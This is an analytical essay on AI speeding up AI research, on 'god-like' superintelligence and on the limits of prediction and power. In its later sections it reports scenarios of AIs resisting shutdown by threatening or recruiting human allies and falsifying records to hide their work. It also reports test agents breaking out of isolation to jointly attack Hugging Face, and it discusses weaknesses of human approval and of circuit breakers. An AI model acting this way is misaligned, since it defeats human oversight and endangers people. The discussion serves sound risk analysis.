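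The data can't settle which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates would not change if the true share was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it shifted over the decade. Whitfill and Wu also worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. Other models often leave the question out. Tadepalli, whose simulations accelerated about half the time, did not model shortages of computing for experiments or training.

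### What AI has done for research so far

AI systems already help with AI research, but today's multiplier is hard to measure. No company runs the same research programme with and without AI, and the available figures mostly measure coding.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

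The company got close to double only in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The gain was about 50% under the strictest controls for other changes at the company. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain. The setting was also favourable, since the company did not limit AI use.

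The extra code roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle, and reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The number of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, so quality did not obviously suffer.

In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a larger gap between writing code and finishing software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. The table lists these results with several figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

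| Measure | Change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Anthropic, reporting on itself |
| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff | About 4 times | The staff's own estimates |
| Productivity of technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers' own estimates |
| Coding activity | Up to 2.8 times | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
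| Pull requests per developer at one company | Nearly 2 times | He and colleagues, from company records |
| Software releases | 1.3 times | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |

These figures come from different groups of people, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the largest gains are in the amount of code, and the smallest is in finished products. We would expect this from Amdahl's law if AI speeds up writing code much more than the work that follows. Self-assessments can also be badly wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high.

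AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to the company's R&D Automation Index. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the following month, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. These findings are compatible, because even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Naam's finding that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on real research tasks also suggests that the multiplier is still small.

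The multiplier could still become large later. A company that automates 90% of its research and waits for people to do the rest may see a modest gain, and then a much bigger one when it automates the last 10%.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is already enough to make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in human staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A better model makes research more productive, which leads to more efficient algorithms, which lead to a better model. Progress speeds up by itself if

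(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the calculation uses a return of 1. Judging from past models, the index rises about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. To meet the condition, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than 15% more productive.

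To estimate the actual gain, they take Anthropic's fourfold figure at face value and assume that AI gave no help in February 2025. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

The conclusion is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated gain. But if the true productivity gain is only twofold, the gain per point is about 4%, below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the past year and a half may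 understate the effect of the newest models.

Even if the condition is met, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training an AI requires two processes that each take half the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they improved it until it needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would double, and then progress would stall until someone improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". It would look like the start of an intelligence explosion while it was happening.

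The acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as research on algorithms, mathematics and much of programming. That would matter most for the last step of the AI 2027 calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an AI vastly better than people at AI research will be able to transfer much of its skill to other fields. They allow only about half as much progress for this step as for the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. If the skills don't transfer, the AI would have to learn each field separately.

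## What "creating a god" could mean

The last milestone in the AI 2027 calculation is an AI that is far better than the best human professional at every cognitive task. Many people call such an AI a god, some as a warning, some in hope, and others to make the idea sound absurd.

### Warning, ambition and ridicule

The best-known warning is Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay in the Financial Times. Ian Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. He thought "AGI" didn't convey how much such a system would change, so he called it "God-like AI". He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He warned that it could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises what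 he wanted from AI companies, including more cooperation, more safety research and openness to government oversight.

Earlier in the essay, Hogarth says that AGI usually means a system that can perform any task humans can. By renaming AGI, he treats human-level AI and superintelligence as the same thing, so he never addresses how one turns into the other.

Readers of an online copy of the essay disagreed about the phrase. One called it sensationalist and thought it gave critics an easy target. Another defended it as shorthand for an AI with powers traditionally associated with gods. That can be a fairly modest claim, since the gods of Greek myth were often ignorant and easy to trick. Hogarth quotes the Go champion Ke Jie, who said in 2017 that DeepMind's program had become "like a god of Go".

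Journalists often describe the AI industry's ambitions in similar terms. Fortson (2026), in *Masterminds The AI Power List*, reports a widespread belief on the US west coast that the industry will achieve superintelligence within three to six years. He describes superintelligence as a self-improving system smarter than all humans put together, and calls it a "digital god". Giatti (2025), in *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'*, finds that technology leaders increasingly use religious language about AI. The Blaze's *Zuckerberg says AI rivals are trying to create 'God'* reports that Meta's chief executive accused his rivals of "creating God" and disliked their talk of "one true AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Altman, of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. These reports are weak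 evidence that AI companies see themselves as building a god, because the word "God" comes mostly from journalists and a competitor, and Altman's word was "singularity".

The idea of a single god also depends on takeoff being fast. Hogarth's *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* summarises Bostrom's argument that one project could overtake all the others during an intelligence explosion and become dominant. If progress is slower, several companies or countries could have AIs of similar ability, and none would be all-powerful.

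The web developer Maciej Cegłowski ridiculed belief in superintelligence in a 2016 talk, which he published as *Superintelligence* on his site Idle Words. He calls it "Religion 2.0", a way for atheists to have a God by imagining that they will build one. He says the imagined AI has all the attributes of God, being omnipotent, omniscient and either benevolent or the Devil. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again in June 2026, describing its target as the fear that an AI will "bootstrap itself into a god".

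The word "god" covers very different claims. Fortson's digital god would surpass all of humanity together, which is the second of the three levels of "god-like" ability. Cegłowski's god would be above even the third level, because physics and mathematics limit any real mind.

### "It would be a god, so it can't happen"

People who find the idea of a god-like AI ridiculous may be reasoning like this:

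1. A superintelligent AI would be a god.
2. Nobody can build a god.
3. So nobody can build a superintelligent AI.

The argument works only if "god" means the same thing in both premises. If a god is omniscient and omnipotent, premise 2 is true, but premise 1 is false, because an AI can greatly exceed human performance without knowing everything. If a god is just something far more capable than people, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 needs an argument, because AlphaGo, which Ke Jie likened to a "god of Go", was real.

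Cegłowski offers a more careful version, suggesting that we judge strange ideas from the outside as well as on their merits. If visitors in robes present a brilliant case that a UFO is coming, you should still notice that they look like a cult. He thinks believers in superintelligence look similar, because they promise immortality, say the matter is urgent and ask for money.

This is a reasonable way to treat an argument you can't assess yourself, but the result depends on what you compare the idea with. Most prophecies of the end of the world have failed, while some technologies that once sounded like magic now exist. In an example from Cegłowski's own talk, alchemists dreamed of turning one element into another, and physicists eventually learned how. The gold they can make is radioactive, and the same physics led to the atomic bomb. Cegłowski tells this story to show how little we understand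 about minds, but it also shows that a mystical-sounding dream can come true in a more dangerous form than the dreamers expected.

He also opens with a case in which scientists took an apocalyptic idea seriously. Before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and physicists calculated that it would not. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to do this, but nobody can do a similar calculation for AI.

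A critic who concludes that superintelligence can't happen, or wouldn't matter, needs arguments about AI itself, and Cegłowski offers several. He says Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well Hawking understood cats. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus that were damaging farms. These examples show that the more intelligent side doesn't always get what it wants. But people routinely get cats into carriers with food, gloves or help from someone else, and humans remained in control of Australia after failing to wipe out the emus.

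His argument about isolated experts is better. He says that Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips because their ability depends on a whole civilisation. An AI without access to factories, suppliers and workers would have the same problem. But companies are connecting AI to the economy, so the strength of this argument depends on how much access AI will have.

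Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, answers Cegłowski's arguments about AI in detail and discusses the comparison with religion separately. The computer scientist Cal Newport also combines mockery with a claim about AI. His first point in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* is only that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI, which could be true even if somebody else could create it.

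### "It is superintelligent, so it can do anything"

People who fear or hope for a god may make the opposite mistake:

1. The AI is superintelligent, so it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.
2. Anything that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains can do whatever it wants.
3. So the AI can do whatever it wants.

Premise 2 goes from "much better than us" to "able to do anything physically possible". People are far better than chimpanzees at almost every intellectual task, but they can't prevent earthquakes. To justify the premise, you would need to show that the AI keeps improving until it reaches the physical limits, and that it can get the materials, energy and information it needs.

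This mistake can also end useful discussion. If someone proposes a safeguard, anyone can reply that a superintelligence would find a way around it, without saying how. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that we shouldn't rule out an AI doing something just because no human has managed it.

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), the researcher Michael Wulfsohn imagines an intelligence explosion that suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. He would have put the probability of this scenario well below 50%, yet for a time he could hardly think about any other. It frightened him, but the thought of such an intelligence also inspired him. The scenario preoccupied him less once he began to study other possibilities, such as several world powers getting advanced AI at about the same time. One commenter said that most people who worked on extinction risk from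 AI did not believe in an extreme version of the god scenario.

### Omniscience and the weather

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces acting on it. He wrote that if this intelligence could also analyse all that information, the future would be as plain to it as the past.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains why even an extremely powerful real mind would fall short of omniscience. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. The weather is chaotic, and after about ten days, detailed forecasts are worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

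Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every T days. If it starts at e, then after t days it is

e × 2^(t/T)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some level E, which happens after

t = T × log₂(E/e) days.

If errors double every T days, making the first measurements k times more accurate adds only T × log₂(k) days to the forecast. When T is two days, measurements that are a million times more accurate add 2 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 40 days. Extending a ten-day forecast to a year would then require measurements about 10⁵³ times more accurate.

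Even 40 days is an overestimate, because errors the size of a single cloud grow much faster in the real atmosphere than errors the size of a storm, so removing the smallest errors gains less time than the formula implies. Perfect measurements are also impossible. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that chaos can make this uncertainty affect large objects surprisingly soon.

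Thinking faster doesn't remove this limit. A fast mind could finish its calculations sooner, but it would still start from imperfect measurements. But it could predict some things about a chaotic system, such as averages. For example, July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can tell you whether it will rain there on a given day next July. In some systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

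Human brains may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson think this might make people harder to manipulate, because an AI could not always predict how someone would respond.

Several readers replied in the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an online copy of the post. One pointed out that intelligence is about steering events as well as predicting them. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that work in any weather, and a casino makes money without knowing where the roulette ball will land. Another reader said that a sensible AI would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details.

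A third reader observed that small pushes can have large effects in a chaotic system, so an AI that understood such a system well enough might control it with very little force. But the AI would have to keep measuring the system and correcting its pushes, because if it lost contact, its influence would soon disappear among the other disturbances.

Another reader objected that the post mixes up two questions: whether a superintelligence would know everything, and whether it could be far more capable than us. The reader imagined an AI that did the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. It would not be omniscient, but it would do about 125,000 times as much thinking as all of humanity.

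### Ceilings on power

In his paper on intelligence explosions, Ord lists the points at which an AI's improvement might stop. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict everything. It could also lose a game if its opponent started with a big enough advantage, just as the best chess program can't win with only a king against a king and queen.

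The other ceilings may be much lower:

- **Resources.** An AI in our solar system has only one star to power it, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. It could spread to others, but no faster than light.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a given amount of computing than some other kind of program would.
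- **Training data.** Some knowledge is missing from the data that AI developers have or could collect in time, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- **The starting AI.** Its own weaknesses may prevent it from reaching any of the other limits.

Ord warns that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the highest possible level of intelligence, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. If explosions stopped earlier, two of them might end at different levels, depending on their hardware and methods.

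A limit that rules out a god may still be very far above human ability. Ord doesn't estimate how far above it any of these limits are, and nobody has a good way to do so. The resource limit, for example, would hardly constrain an AI in its first few years, when even a tiny fraction of the sun's energy would be more than it could use.

Believers also think of God as good, but Bostrom defines superintelligence only by ability. Cegłowski doubts that a highly intelligent AI would have a single simple goal, and jokes that one built to make paper clips would spend its time writing poems about them. Even if he is right, complicated goals can be harmful. One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, was more afraid of an AI designed as a "friendly god" than of almost any other, arguing that leaders who claimed to be doing good have caused most of history's violence.

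### How much growth would a takeover take?

Hanson objected in 2008 that a week-long takeover would require the AI's capability to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude. When a reader brought up what a superintelligence could do, someone, apparently Hanson, replied that the real question was how easy it would be to create one.

Twenty orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 billion billion. If we measure an AI's capability by how many people's work it can do, an AI that started equal to one person would end up equal to more than 12 billion times the world's population. Matching everyone alive would take only about ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings.

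Hanson may have had a different measure in mind, or an AI that started far below human level. But his figure was a guess, and it looks too high for an AI that can already do what a person can. Even 33 doublings in a week would mean one every five hours, so his doubt about the timing still holds.

Copying an AI is also a much quicker way to add labour than making it more intelligent. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses a colleague's estimates to calculate that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would cover more than eight of the ten orders of magnitude without improving the AI.

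### Danger without a god

Karnofsky uses these numbers to argue that human-level AIs could defeat humanity without becoming superintelligent. Several hundred million copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1. They could earn money, rent more computers and develop weapons. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

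Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to do this, and leaves the reasons for later posts. He thinks they could avoid being switched off by recruiting or threatening human allies, who would buy property and run servers for them. They might also falsify a company's records to show that they were doing ordinary work. This is the least certain part of his argument, because the AIs would have to do it all before enough people noticed.

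The AIs would also have to cooperate. If different companies' AIs worked against each other, or some of them helped people, large numbers of them would be much less dangerous. There is already some evidence that AI agents can cooperate without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. But these agents were all working on the same test, and coordinating a takeover would be far harder.

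Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument on ability instead of numbers. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that an AI much better than humans on only one or two dimensions might have a decisive advantage. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as their opponents but defeated much larger societies with relatively small advantages in technology and planning.

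The conquistadors also had help from smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies, so the comparison is weak evidence that a small advantage is enough by itself. But it supports Karnofsky's suggestion that a small, capable group can gain power by recruiting people on the other side.

If either argument is right, proving that an AI can't be a god does little to show that it is safe. Its safety would still depend on which one or two dimensions it was better on. An AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers might be dangerous, unlike one that is superhuman at Go.

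### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that modern people are biologically almost the same as our distant ancestors but far more powerful, because we have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with unaided people.

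They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they hope to prevent a capable AI from getting much power. People who worry about superintelligence usually think this is hopeless, and try instead to make sure that a powerful AI will have good aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people are slow, which is why a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. But they think speed matters in few other real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic system and leave people in overall control.

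Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance plays such a large part in these tasks that people are already close to the limit. This now looks doubtful for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people often give to charity willingly, so this doesn't test whether AI can persuade them to act against their interests. But it does suggest that skilled human persuaders are not near the limit.

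Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky mainly about whether people will let AI have power. Karnofsky expects companies to put AIs in charge of more and more work because it is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be slow and cautious wherever mistakes have serious consequences. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, gives a counterexample. After an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, but it was soon back online and millions of people were still relying on it for facts. This shows that a company can be careless with a widely used product, but not that companies would be as careless with a reactor or a weapons system.

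Speed makes it harder to keep power away from an AI while still using it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation is lost, and approval can become a formality. That had begun to happen at the software company He and colleagues studied, where reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures like monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and automatic circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. If a person takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm, an AI running at 100 times human speed has the equivalent of almost 17 hours to think. A circuit breaker can respond at once, but only to problems its designers anticipated.
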